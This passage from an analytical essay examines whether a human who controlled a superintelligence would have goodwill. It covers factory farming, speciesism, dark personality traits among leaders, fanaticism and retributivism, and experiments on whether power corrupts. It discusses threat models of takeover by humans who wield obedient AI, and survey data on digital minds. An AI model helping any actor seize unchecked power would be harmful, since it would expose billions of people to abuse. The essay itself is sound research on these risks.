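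The worldwide share of farmed animals living on factory farms is harder to estimate. In *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates*, Anthis and Anthis (2019) put it at 74 percent for land animals and over 90 percent for all farmed animals, including fish. They warn that the land-animal figure relies heavily on an older source whose method is unclear, and they classify virtually all farmed fish as factory-farmed despite having little data on how those fish live. The 74 percent covers animals alive at any one time. The share of slaughtered land animals that came from factory farms is probably higher, because chickens are the land animals most likely to live on such farms and farmers replace them several times a year.

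Factory farming did not exist in 1900. Reliable worldwide slaughter counts don't go back that far, but FAO figures in Food Business MEA's *Chicken consumption rises as poultry becomes fastest-growing global meat* show that the supply of poultry rose from under 3 kilograms per person in 1961 to 17 kilograms in 2022. The population also grew from about 3 billion to 8 billion, so the total supply rose about fifteenfold. Fishcount estimates that the number of farmed fish killed rose ninefold between 1990 and 2019. In 2024 the number of land animals slaughtered rose by 1.85 percent, about twice as fast as the human population.

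Whether this bears on premise 5 depends on whether animals are among those who must live well in an acceptable future. About 31 billion farmed land animals are alive at any time, roughly four for each human. If they count, the present world is nowhere near acceptable, and a richer version of it might be worse. The owner Herd imagines, who asks only for people's lives to improve, might never mention animals.

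### Cheap food as an excuse

Optimists can answer that people cage hens to make eggs cheaper, not out of hatred for hens. Many of the people who buy those eggs love their dogs, and American states punish people who torture animals, although most states exempt customary farming practices. We would expect this pattern from people who dislike cruelty but dislike expensive food more. In the formula, they give a chicken's welfare a small positive weight, w, but accept cruelty because the cost of avoiding it, c, is larger than w × b. A superintelligence that could make perfect meat without animals would reduce c to almost nothing.

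If this is right, people should choose the kinder option when it is nearly free, or when everyone has to share the cost. Some votes suggest that they do. In 2016, about 78 percent of Massachusetts voters approved a ban on selling eggs, veal and pork from farms that confine hens, calves or breeding pigs too tightly for them to turn around. In 2018, about 63 percent of Californians approved Proposition 12, which required 24 square feet of floor space for each breeding pig and cage-free housing for hens. Both laws also cover food produced in other states. Pork producers challenged California's law, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 2023.

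More ambitious measures have failed. In 2022, 63 percent of Swiss voters rejected an initiative to end factory farming. It would have given livestock farms up to 25 years to meet organic standards and applied similar rules to imports. In 2024, nearly two thirds of Denver's voters rejected a ban on slaughterhouses. On the same day, about 85 percent of voters in Sonoma County, California, rejected a ban on large livestock farms.

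These votes don't quite establish that voters will help animals only while meat stays cheap. Denver had a single slaughterhouse, which killed lambs. If it had closed, its workers would have lost their jobs, and other plants could have killed the lambs instead, so even a voter who cared a great deal about lambs could have voted no. Switzerland already had some of the strictest farm-animal laws in the world, so its voters may have thought they had done enough. The Swiss result is still more worrying for an optimist about human values, because one of the world's richest electorates rejected the proposal even though it allowed 25 years to adjust.

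### What people say, vote for and buy

People also vote for animal welfare standards that they don't pay for as shoppers. When Massachusetts voted for such standards, just over a tenth of American hens lived outside cages, although cage-free eggs were widely available.

This need not be hypocrisy. Suppose cage-free eggs cost $1 more per dozen. A hen lays about 300 eggs a year, so keeping one hen out of a cage costs the people who eat her eggs $25 a year. A shopper who values a hen's year outside a cage at ten cents won't pay $25 for it. But a law that makes everyone pay might free five million hens, which he values at $500,000, and it would still cost him only $25. He is like Christiano's nobles, who sensibly voted for a tax while giving nothing to charity. On this account, his vote is better evidence of his goodwill than his shopping is.

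The calculation assumes that his concern grows with each additional hen, but the evidence on charitable giving suggested that most people's concern doesn't add up that way. A less flattering explanation is that a voter can feel kind without expecting to pay for it, because one vote almost never decides an election.

Some shoppers think they already pay for humane treatment. In a 2017 poll described in Sentience Institute's *99% of US farmed animals live on factory farms, study shows* (2019), 75 percent of American adults said they usually bought humane products, but only about 1 percent of the country's farmed animals lived outside factory farms. "Humane" has no fixed meaning, and packaging encourages the mistake, so many respondents may have been misled rather than dishonest. But the mistake is convenient for them, and most people could check in a few minutes.

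The same poll found that 47 percent of adults agreed with banning slaughterhouses. Few of them can have thought about how a ban would change what they eat. Denver's voters, who had to consider a real ban, were much less willing to support one.

### When the kinder option arrives

Cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells without raising or killing a whole animal, comes closest to a direct test of premise 2. If people harm animals only because doing so is cheaper, they should switch once a substitute costs the same.

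Van Loo, Caputo and Lusk (2020), in *Consumer preferences for farm-raised meat, lab-grown meat, and plant-based meat alternatives*, asked more than 1,800 American consumers to choose between kinds of meat and substitutes at various prices. At equal prices, 72 percent of those who chose any product chose farm-raised beef, 5 percent chose lab-grown meat, and the rest chose plant-based products. Beef kept a majority even when the researchers modelled halving the price of the alternatives.

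Hardly any of these people had tasted cultivated meat, and they may have expected it to be worse or unsafe. A superintelligence could presumably fix the flavour and prove the meat safe. Still, the result shows that c includes more than money. Habit and suspicion of unfamiliar food also count, and greater wealth doesn't obviously reduce either.

Several governments have since outlawed the substitute, cultivated meat. Italy banned its production and sale in 2023. Florida and Alabama banned its sale in 2024, and by the end of 2025 seven American states had permanent or temporary bans. Almost no shops sold it at the time, and anyone who disliked the idea could have chosen not to buy it.

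Legislators may have wanted to protect ranchers, who would lose their living if the product succeeded. Abundance would remove that motive, since a rancher with a guaranteed fortune doesn't need to sell cattle. But Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, presented his state's ban as resistance to a global elite that wanted to change what ordinary people eat, and a fortune would not remove a motive based on identity. The bans are also weaker evidence about ordinary people than the referendums are, because they were passed by politicians, who may care more about organised farmers than about the average voter.

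### Why a pig counts for less than a dog

Psychologists use the term "speciesism" for the tendency to give beings different moral worth because of their species. In *The Moral Standing of Animals* (2019), Caviola, Everett and Faber measured it with a questionnaire that included statements such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans." Over five studies, they found that scores stayed stable for at least four weeks and predicted people's food choices and how people divided donations between causes. People valued some species less than others even after the researchers accounted for beliefs about each species' intelligence and capacity to feel.

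People with higher scores also tended to show more racism, sexism and homophobia, and a stronger general preference for social hierarchy. This weakens the reply that cruelty to chickens is irrelevant to the treatment of people, because whatever makes someone discount other species seems to overlap with what makes them discount other humans. The overlap is only partial, since many people with no prejudice against any human group eat chicken every week.

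Children are much less speciesist than adults. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Wilks, Caviola and colleagues gave 622 people, including children aged five to nine, dilemmas in which they could save either humans or animals. Many children valued a dog's life as much as a person's, and most would have saved ten pigs over one human. Nearly all the adults chose one human over even a hundred dogs or pigs. Wilks and colleagues conclude that people probably learn from their society to rank humans so far above animals.

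A child who starts out valuing pigs can grow into an adult who doesn't. This is good news for optimists who expect reflection to undo what culture has taught, but it is also a warning, because the change can happen without the person ever hearing an argument for it.

### The meat paradox

Most people who eat meat also say they don't want animals to suffer. Psychologists call this the meat paradox, and many think people live with the conflict by persuading themselves that the animals they eat have less of a mind.

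In *Don't Mind Meat?*, Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012) tested whether eating meat leads people to credit animals with less of a mind. In one experiment, meat eaters rated the mental abilities of a cow and a sheep after being told that one would go on living in a field and the other would be slaughtered for meat. They rated the animal bound for slaughter as having less of a mind. In another experiment, all the participants wrote about how meat is produced, and those who expected to eat beef or lamb afterwards rated the animal's mind lower than those who expected to eat an apple. Both experiments had fewer than 150 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

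People can also accept the facts about an animal's mind and treat them as irrelevant. In *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less*, Piazza and Loughnan (2016) told participants about highly intelligent animals. The information affected how much moral standing participants gave to tapirs and an invented alien species, but made little difference for pigs, which people in their society eat.

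In *Rationalizing Meat Consumption* (2015), Piazza and colleagues asked people why eating meat was acceptable. Between 83 and 91 percent of the answers were that it was natural, normal, necessary or nice. "Necessary" was the most common answer, and it would no longer be true in a world of abundance. "Nice" would no longer be a reason either if a substitute tasted just as good. But people who eat meat because it is natural or normal would still have their reasons.

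### Malice, indifference and denial

These findings suggest three different attitudes behind the harm, and abundance would affect each of them differently.

Malice means wanting the animal to suffer, which is a negative w. It plays some part in dogfighting and private cruelty but almost none in farming, where nobody profits from a hen's pain itself. Abundance would make malice worse, because a cruel person could indulge it without giving anything up.

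Someone indifferent to animals gives their welfare no weight (w = 0). Such a person has no objection to a substitute for meat, so factory farms would close if cultivated meat became better and cheaper than meat from live animals. But if machines did all the work, meat from live animals would cost less too, and an indifferent ruler who preferred a traditional roast would have no reason to give it up.

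Motivated denial is the most hopeful of the three. Someone who has to tell himself that pigs feel little presumably cares about them at least a little, because otherwise he would have no need for the denial. His w is positive, but he underestimates b, the benefit to the pig of being spared. Bastian's experiment with the apple suggests that the denial weakens when people no longer expect to eat meat. Abundance might therefore bring out goodwill that people already had. This could take a long time, because someone who has eaten pork for fifty years would also have to admit what he had been doing.

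Nobody has measured how many people are indifferent and how many are in denial, and buying meat is consistent with either. The votes in Massachusetts and California suggest that many people are in denial, since an indifferent voter would have had no reason to risk higher prices. It is harder to infer how the same people would act if treating animals better cost them nothing, and the record of whaling is discouraging. Kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps during the nineteenth century, but whalers began selling to makers of soap and margarine, and the annual catch peaked in the 1960s. Most countries stopped commercial whaling only in the 1980s, after stocks had collapsed and millions of people had come to admire whales.

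### Wild animals and digital minds

People also have great power over wild animals, and have mostly used it without thinking about them. Hunters killed many wild mammals for profit, but farmers and builders who cleared land usually had nothing against the animals living there. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals together. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals weigh about 60 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute. The nineteenth-century estimates rest on limited data, and weight shows how far people displaced other mammals but not how well those mammals lived.

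Sentient AI systems, meaning those able to have experiences, might have no more leverage than animals do. Nobody knows whether such systems will exist, but *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports how Americans view them, based on surveys of 3,500 adults in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, one in five believed that some AI systems were already sentient. If sentient AI existed, 38 percent would support giving it legal rights, while 69 percent supported a ban on creating it.

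In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. The median researcher gave a 25 percent chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and the median member of the public gave 30 percent. In both groups, more people supported protecting the welfare of such systems than opposed it, but support was far lower than for protecting animals.

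Animals already fare badly despite that higher level of support, and survey answers about sentient machines are an even weaker guide to behavior than answers about slaughterhouses, since nobody yet has to give anything up for the machines. Digital minds would also pose a problem for premise 2 that farm animals do not. Abundance might let people stop farming animals without giving up anything they would miss, but if digital minds did the work that produced the abundance, their owners would have a strong motive to believe that the minds felt nothing.

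## Cruel and callous personalities, and how often they reach power

Nearly everyone who eats meat shares power over farm animals, but a superintelligence might have a single owner. Premise 4 of the optimistic case is that this owner would be enough like most people to share their goodwill. The premise fails if people who lack goodwill are unusually likely to win power.

### Four dark traits

Psychologists who study malice usually measure four personality traits. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on how such traits could affect the long-term future, defines them roughly as follows. People high in psychopathy are callous and feel little guilt, and many are also impulsive and antisocial. Narcissists think they are unusually important and feel entitled to special treatment. Machiavellians think it is acceptable to exploit other people, and do so to reach ambitious goals. Sadists enjoy other people's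 suffering, whether they cause it or only watch.

Only sadism implies that w, the weight a person puts on a stranger's benefit, is negative. A purely callous person has a w near 0, and a Machiavellian hurts people when he gains by it. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, suggests that people with dark traits often behave badly for instrumental reasons, and that a world leader surrounded by abundance would have fewer such reasons. This seems right about Machiavellians. It is less reassuring about narcissists, whose desire for admiration may never be satisfied, and it does not apply to sadists, who enjoy hurting people and would be freer to do it.

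The traits tend to occur together. *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature* (2017), a meta-analysis, found substantial correlations between psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. In 2018 Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed that all dark traits share a common core, which they called D. Scientific American's *The Dark Core of Personality* (2018) compares D to general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, so it hardly matters which test a psychologist uses. The same seems to be true of questionnaires about dark traits.

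Moshagen and his colleagues measure D by asking people how strongly they agree, from 1 to 5, with 16 or 70 statements, such as "It is hard for me to see someone suffering" (where agreement lowers the score). They define D as a tendency to pursue one's own interests ruthlessly, "even when this harms others (or even for the sake of harming others)", while holding beliefs that justify doing so. This definition combines indifference with malice, which we have to distinguish for premise 1, so we can't tell from a high D score whether someone's w is zero or negative.

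### Counting psychopaths and narcissists

*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 16 samples totaling 11,497 adults, none of them from prisons or clinics.

| Samples | Share with psychopathy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| Psychopathy Checklist | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
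| General community | 1.9% | 0–5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Staff of organisations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |

Much of the variation comes from how researchers decide who is a psychopath. Many regard the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised as the best instrument. An interviewer who has also read the person's files scores 20 items, for a total of up to 40, and a score of 30 or more usually counts as psychopathy. Robert Hare developed the checklist with prisoners, and its items include juvenile delinquency and revoked parole, so a callous executive with a clean record scores lower than an equally callous burglar. One of the checklist samples also left out men with antisocial personality disorder, who are especially likely to score high. The 1.2 percent figure may therefore be too low for judging future rulers.

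Most of the other studies used self-report questionnaires, which a clever psychopath can answer dishonestly. Some also used thresholds that partly determine the result. Three studies counted anyone who scored more than two standard deviations above the average of a reference group. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3 percent of that group will always exceed this threshold, however kind or cruel the group is. A study of Australian purchasing staff used a threshold of one and a half standard deviations, which about 7 percent would exceed. Psychopathy is a matter of degree, so no single threshold is correct.

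The 12.9 percent for organisations is weak evidence that psychopaths rise to the top, because it comes from only three samples with 668 people in total. One sample was the staff of an advertising agency, nearly half of whom were low-level employees. Students, who don't hold positions of power, also scored far above the general community.

Estimates of narcissism vary for similar reasons. *What is malevolence?* describes a survey of 43,093 American adults, in which 6.2 percent had narcissistic personality disorder if the diagnosis required at least one symptom to cause problems in their social life or at work. The figure fell to 1 percent if every symptom had to cause distress or impairment. A later meta-analysis, which used the stricter figure from that survey, arrived at 1.9 percent. Both definitions exclude contented narcissists whose self-importance has only helped their careers, though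 they may be the narcissists most likely to gain power.

### People who choose cruelty

The experiments with wallets and casino chips did not give participants a chance to hurt someone for fun. In 2013 the psychologists Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus published two experiments on everyday sadism, their term for the milder cruelty of people who are neither criminals nor patients.

In one experiment, participants chose between several unpleasant jobs, such as cleaning toilets, putting a hand in ice water and killing bugs in a modified coffee grinder. Unknown to the participants, a barrier in the grinder kept the bugs safe. People who had scored high on a sadism questionnaire were more likely to choose killing bugs. In the other experiment, participants could blast an innocent opponent with loud noise. When this took no effort, both sadists and people high in other dark traits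 tended to do it. When participants had to earn the chance by doing a tedious task, only the sadists were willing to.

The sadists gave up something to hurt a person who had done nothing to them, which implies a negative w. But the version in which hurting the person took no effort is closer to the situation of a ruler with a superintelligence, and in that version the sadists were not the only ones who did it. Both experiments used small groups of students, so they show that such people exist but not how common they are.

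Larger surveys give some idea of how common these traits are, though they rely on what people say about themselves. *What is malevolence?* reports answers from more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries who completed the 16-statement version of the D questionnaire. Nearly 17 percent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21 percent said they would take a punch if it meant someone they disliked would receive two, and 12 percent disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable.

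Some of these respondents were surely joking or exaggerating. The statement about hell also refers only to "some people", so a person who agrees may be thinking of one violent stepfather. The answers suggest that a negative w toward particular people is quite common, which is compatible with goodwill toward humanity on average.

### One percent or ten

Herd guessed that about 99 percent of people have more empathy than sadism. A critic replied that roughly 6 percent of people are narcissists and 4 percent are sadists. Allowing for overlap, the critic put the share of people with at least one of these traits at about 8 percent, or 10 percent counting psychopaths.

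Herd's 1 percent and the critic's 10 percent could both be right, because they count different groups. Herd counts people whose ill will toward others outweighs their goodwill, and he thinks most psychopaths are not among them. The critic counts people who pass a threshold for a dark trait, many of whom might still feel slightly more goodwill than ill will.

Which of them matters more depends on what a narcissist with net goodwill would do. Herd thinks many selfish people would enjoy being hailed as the hero who led humanity into a golden age. The critic answers that someone with a superintelligence who wants adoration could, without any ill will, rewire everyone's brain to adore him, or create worlds full of wretched people so that he could save them.

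Nobody has directly measured what Herd estimates. Among the more than two million people who have taken a D questionnaire on its creators' website, about 3 percent average at least 4 out of 5, roughly what someone would score by agreeing with every dark statement and disagreeing with every kind one. People who choose to test how dark their personality is may not be typical, and some of the high scorers are probably callous rather than cruel. Herd's figure is plausible, but the true figure could easily be several times higher.

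### Who wins power

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that people with strong dark traits often rise to power and may well be overrepresented among political, military and business leaders. Machiavellians and narcissists tend to crave power and fame, and having few scruples can help them get both. The paper's main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims. According to Albert Speer, Hitler repeatedly had a film shown of the executions of men who had plotted to kill him.

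They add that technology could greatly increase the harm such a person does. Stalin needed thousands of officials to carry out his orders, and his rule ended when he died. With an obedient AI and a way to copy his mind into a computer, he might have ruled forever, with nobody left to restrain him.

Famous tyrants are weak evidence of how often cruel people reach power, because we remember them for their cruelty. A fair test would list all rulers and count how many had dark traits. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may notice these traits more readily in leaders who did great harm. They also name autocrats who they think ruled comparatively well, including Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius.

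Research on ordinary leaders gives their claim modest support. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) analysed 92 studies and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were somewhat more likely to become leaders (Iowa State University, 2018). The relationship was weak, and Credé said there was no evidence that psychopaths fill every executive suite. Medical News Today reports that they were also slightly less effective as leaders. In an article for SPSP, Landay and Harms say that organisations are failing to screen out men with these tendencies at all.

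Some evidence suggests selection against psychopaths. *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a newer meta-analysis in which people with stronger psychopathic traits did their jobs worse and behaved more destructively at work. Many of them presumably never get far enough to compete for real power. But Althaus and Baumann point out that the psychopathy checklist combines callousness with impulsiveness, and that callous people with good self-control are probably more dangerous. Those people may also be the least likely to be diagnosed, and no current test can reliably detect someone clever enough to lie.

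On a scale from 1 to 5, candidates for German state parliaments scored about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on D than German students. That is a large gap, but the candidates also differ from students in many other ways, including age.

### The arithmetic of selection

A weak tendency can have a larger effect at the very top than in the middle. If a dark trait and the ability to win power both follow bell curves, with a correlation of only 0.1 between them, the person most able to win power among a billion people would have about a 4 percent chance of being in the 1 percent who score highest on the trait. With a correlation of 0.17, the chance would be about 9 percent. Nobody knows whether correlations from ordinary workplaces hold among people competing to rule a country, so the calculation only shows that Landay's weak result is compatible with substantial selection for dark traits.

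A simpler method uses odds. If a share p of people have a trait, and having it multiplies someone's chance of gaining supreme power by k, then the share of rulers with the trait is kp/(1 − p + kp). If 1 percent of people have the trait, the odds that a randomly chosen person has it are 1 to 99. If the trait makes someone ten times as likely to reach the top, the odds that a ruler has it are 10 to 99, so about 9 percent of rulers have it.

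| Share of people with the trait | Share of rulers, odds doubled | Odds multiplied by 5 | Odds multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| 4.5% | 9% | 19% | 32% |
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 53% |

Herd and his critic nearly agree about how much more common cruel or callous people are among those who reach power. Herd thinks 95 percent of the people in control of advanced AI projects have more empathy than sadism, compared with 99 percent of everyone, which implies that the exceptions are about five times as common among those in control. The critic also guessed about five. Herd makes an exception for dictatorships, where he thinks sadists and sociopaths win power.

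A multiplier of ten is plausible because nobody becomes supreme ruler in one step. If someone has to win five contests, and each multiplies a ruthless person's odds by 1.6, the combined multiplier is about ten. Contests that reward trustworthiness would lower it. The multiplier therefore depends on how people come to control a superintelligence, and it is probably higher for someone who seizes control than for someone whom others choose. It describes only the character people bring to power, before power has any chance to change them.

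### People who think others deserve to suffer

Someone can want others to suffer without having any dark trait. Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers' suffering is good in itself, even if it deters nobody. Most people hold some version of it, but they usually apply it to a small number of criminals and want the punishment to end.

*Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a six-country survey on extreme punishment, which asked whether people should create hell if it did not exist. The researchers counted respondents as consistent only if they agreed, said elsewhere that the punishment should last forever, and thought that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, 11 to 14 percent met this standard, compared with 19 to 25 percent in China, Turkey and Saudi Arabia. More than half of respondents said that at least 1 percent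 of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said at least 7 percent.

These figures are uncertain. The researchers surveyed 3,082 people but kept only 1,084, after excluding those who failed attention checks or gave contradictory answers. The questions were strange and abstract, translation may have changed their meaning, and people paid to fill in online surveys often hurry. Someone clicking at random would have met the standard at most about 4 percent of the time, so random clicking can't explain the whole result. But it is easy to agree in a survey that hell should exist, and many of these people might recoil from running it.

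Agreement with creating hell correlated only weakly with sadism, at 0.25. If respondents meant their answers, many people who endorse endless torture would therefore pass a test designed to keep sadists out of power. These people may be conscientious but have a terrible idea of justice.

Fanatics are the most worrying group of this kind. *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines them as people who are certain of their doctrine, hate those outside it and accept any means of defeating them. Unlike most people with dark traits, many would die for their cause. The essay estimates that 500 million to a billion people, or 6 to 12 percent of humanity, are fanatics. This estimate is very rough because it relies mainly on surveys about support for ideological violence, and people may not act as their answers suggest. The essay attributes 69 percent of deaths from mass violence since 1800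 to fanatical regimes and movements.

A commenter objects that the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism resulted more from an imbalance of power than from ideology. The reply is that a ruler who only wants to conquer has no reason to inflict endless suffering on people he has already defeated. A ruler with a superintelligence would have nothing left to conquer, so his beliefs about what people deserve would matter more than his ambition.

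Fanatics may currently be at a disadvantage in competing for power. By the essay's count, they clearly govern only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, which together have about 2 percent of the world's population. Fanatics reject inconvenient evidence and drive away allies, which hurts them in a long competition. But the essay notes that they have often come to power suddenly, through coups and revolutions. These weaknesses would matter much less to a group that had just seized a superintelligence.

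### One sadist against many indifferent rulers

An indifferent ruler can do enormous damage as a by-product of pursuing other aims, as factory farming shows. But he has no reason to make anyone suffer more than those aims require, and if they don't involve people, he may leave people alone or let them die out. A sadistic ruler would use his intelligence and wealth to make suffering worse.

Suppose there are a hundred possible rulers, each equally likely to win. Ninety would give all eight billion people good lives, nine are indifferent and would produce futures that are neither good nor bad, and one is a sadist. The average outcome is good only if the sadist's future is less than ninety times as bad as a kind ruler's future is good. If a tormented life is as bad as a good life is good, the sadist would need 720 billion victims to bring the average down to zero. That is far more people than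 have ever lived, but a sadist who could create digital minds and settle other galaxies might reach that number, while a kind ruler who only wanted the people now alive to be comfortable would stop at eight billion.

This comparison assumes that the sadist always wants more victims, but he might be satisfied with as many as he could watch. *What is malevolence?* lists as an open question whether sadists would want to cause suffering they could not observe. A retributivist who believed that 1 percent of the people now alive deserved to suffer forever would condemn 80 million people, and even if he could not watch, he might not be satisfied until all of them were in torment.

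Dividing power among several people does not necessarily reduce the risk. If each of ten rulers independently has a 9 percent chance of being a sadist, there is about a 61 percent chance that at least one of them is. Herd's argument that a group dilutes the wishes of its worst member applies if the ten have to decide everything together. If they instead divide the universe equally and leave one another alone, any sadist among them keeps a tenth of it, and *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that cruel rulers controlling even 1 percent of it could cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

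## How power changes the people who hold it

A ruler who starts out kind may not stay kind. Premise 3 of the optimistic case is that secure power preserves or strengthens goodwill. Lord Acton, a nineteenth-century British historian, wrote that power tends to corrupt and that absolute power corrupts absolutely. If he was right, power lowers w, the weight a ruler puts on other people's benefit. Psychologists have tested this by giving people a little power, or asking them to remember having some, and watching how they behave.

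### Loosened inhibitions

In 2003 the psychologist Dacher Keltner and two colleagues proposed that power loosens inhibition. They argued that people with power act on their desires because they expect rewards and little interference, while people without it watch for threats and hold back. Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* recounts an experiment in which researchers put students in groups of three, made one the leader and later brought in a plate of cookies. The leaders were more likely to take an extra one. Nautilus' *Why power brings out your true self* describes another experiment, in which researchers left an irritating fan running near each participant. Those whom the researchers had first led to feel powerful more often switched it off or pushed it away.

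The theory doesn't imply that power makes people unkind, since someone who stops holding back may turn out to be generous. But Keltner draws a darker conclusion in *The science behind why power corrupts* (2016). He argues that people gain power by paying attention to others and that power then makes them stop, which he calls the power paradox. Fair Observer, presenting the same argument, lists lying, cheating, shoplifting and taking sweets from children among the things people do more as they gain power or rise in social class. Class is a poor substitute for power here, because researchers can't randomly assign people to be rich.

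Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006) tested whether power makes people worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. They asked 57 students to recall either having power over someone or being in someone else's power, and then to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. A third of those who recalled having power drew the letter so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 percent of the others.

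This finding has replicated badly. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the experiment in person and online and found an overall odds ratio of 0.85 (95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.33). An odds ratio of 1 means that power makes no difference, and Galinsky's percentages imply an odds ratio of about 3.6. Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, tried to reproduce another published test of power and perspective-taking, and FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* records that attempt as a failure.

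The evidence for Keltner's theory has similar problems. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* (2019) repeated a 113-person experiment with 295 people and did not reproduce the effect of power on people's readiness to pursue what they want. That effect is central to the theory.

Experiments may have failed to show that power changes people because of the method they used. In two preregistered studies reported in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, the standard techniques for making people feel powerful did not significantly change how powerful they felt. Remembering a time when you were in charge may not be enough to change anyone, so we can learn little from these failures about whether real power does.

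### Leaders who could take real money

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), gave students power over other people's pay. In their first experiment, 162 randomly chosen leaders each made one anonymous decision about how to pay themselves and their followers, who sat in the same room and had no say. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 points and cost the follower 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, to gain 150 points and cost the follower 180.

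Bendahan and colleagues varied power by giving leaders either one or three followers and either three or four options. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader chose a harmful option.

| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

In the second experiment, the students first voted on what a responsible leader should do, and only 3 percent chose the harmful option. The researchers told everyone the result and then had 168 leaders make 15 decisions in three stages of five. Seventy-two of the leaders, chosen at random, gained two more followers in the second stage and the very harmful option in the third. Among leaders who had not endorsed taking, 47 percent of those with low power never took anything in the last two stages, compared with only 19 percent of those with high power.

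Leaders who scored higher on an honesty questionnaire took less at the start, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of gaining power. That effect was more than twice as large among leaders with high testosterone as among those with low testosterone.

Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts, and suggest that it dulls the discomfort of breaking a social norm. But their results could have occurred without any change in the leaders' values. The ordinary harmful option always took a total of 60 points from followers, so with three followers each lost only 20, and a leader may have felt that he was hurting nobody very much. The fourth option also tempted leaders with a larger gain. Someone who is willing to harm others only for 100 points or more will refuse 50 and accept 150 without his values changing. The timing fits this explanation, because the estimated chance that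 a high-power leader took from followers in all five rounds of a stage rose only from 20 to 25 percent when he gained followers, and then to 39 percent when the more lucrative option appeared.

It may not matter to a ruler's subjects whether power has changed him or only given him a larger temptation. He could also spread a harm across billions of people, so that each person's loss seemed trivial to him.

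### Better people and worse people

Power may affect people differently depending on what they were like before. Katherine DeCelles and her co-authors tested this in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). They measured moral identity, which is how important traits such as being caring, fair and generous are to someone's sense of self. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts* describes the laboratory part, in which 102 undergraduates wrote about either a time they felt powerful or an ordinary day. Each student was then told that they could take up to ten points from a pool of 500 shared with other people. Taking more improved a student's odds of winning $100, but if the group took too much, nobody could win.

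Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, however strong their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5. DeCelles and her co-authors also surveyed 173 working adults. Among people with a weak moral identity, assertive people were more likely than passive ones to admit cheating their employer in the past week, but among people with a strong moral identity, they were less likely to admit it.

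This is the best experimental support for the optimistic view, since it suggests power can make decent people more considerate. But the laboratory result comes from about a hundred students and relies on the same recall exercise that later researchers found unreliable. It also fits poorly with Bendahan's finding that honest leaders were no less affected by power, although honesty and moral identity are different traits.

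Some field evidence supports DeCelles's view that character matters. In an experiment described in an LSE blog post, researchers made 108 managers feel powerful on five of ten workdays. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why being in charge could be making you worse at your job* (2018), feeling powerful tended to make managers abusive, but agreeable managers seemed able to resist this effect. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* reports that power increases the sense of entitlement mainly in people who already badly wanted power. Someone who had fought to control a superintelligence would probably have wanted power that badly.

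### How far a classroom resembles absolute power

The leaders in Bendahan's experiment were students who held power for less than a day and won or lost a few dollars with each choice. No experiment has given anyone power for decades, so none can detect changes that take that long.

In one respect, however, these leaders were more like the owner of an unrivalled superintelligence than any king was, because nobody could overthrow them, punish them or find out who they were. Many still took the money, so people sometimes abuse power even when they don't feel threatened. But money was still scarce in the experiment. The students wanted more of it, whereas a ruler who already has everything money can buy would gain nothing by taking a subject's share.

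### The case that secure power purifies

Herd (2026) thinks Acton noticed a real correlation between power and corruption but misread its cause. In his view, competition for power corrupts people, and until now everyone with power has had to compete for it. Many monarchs faced torture and death, for themselves and their families, if they lost the throne. They also aged and fell ill like anyone else. Advisers seeking favours told them what they wanted to hear.

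An obedient superintelligence would remove all these pressures at once. Herd argues that people's behavior depends largely on their circumstances, and that how they behave slowly shapes their character. A ruler who is safe, rich and well informed should therefore start to behave better, and over the centuries become a better person. Herd makes an exception for people who are extremely sadistic or lacking in empathy, whom he does not expect to improve however safe they are.

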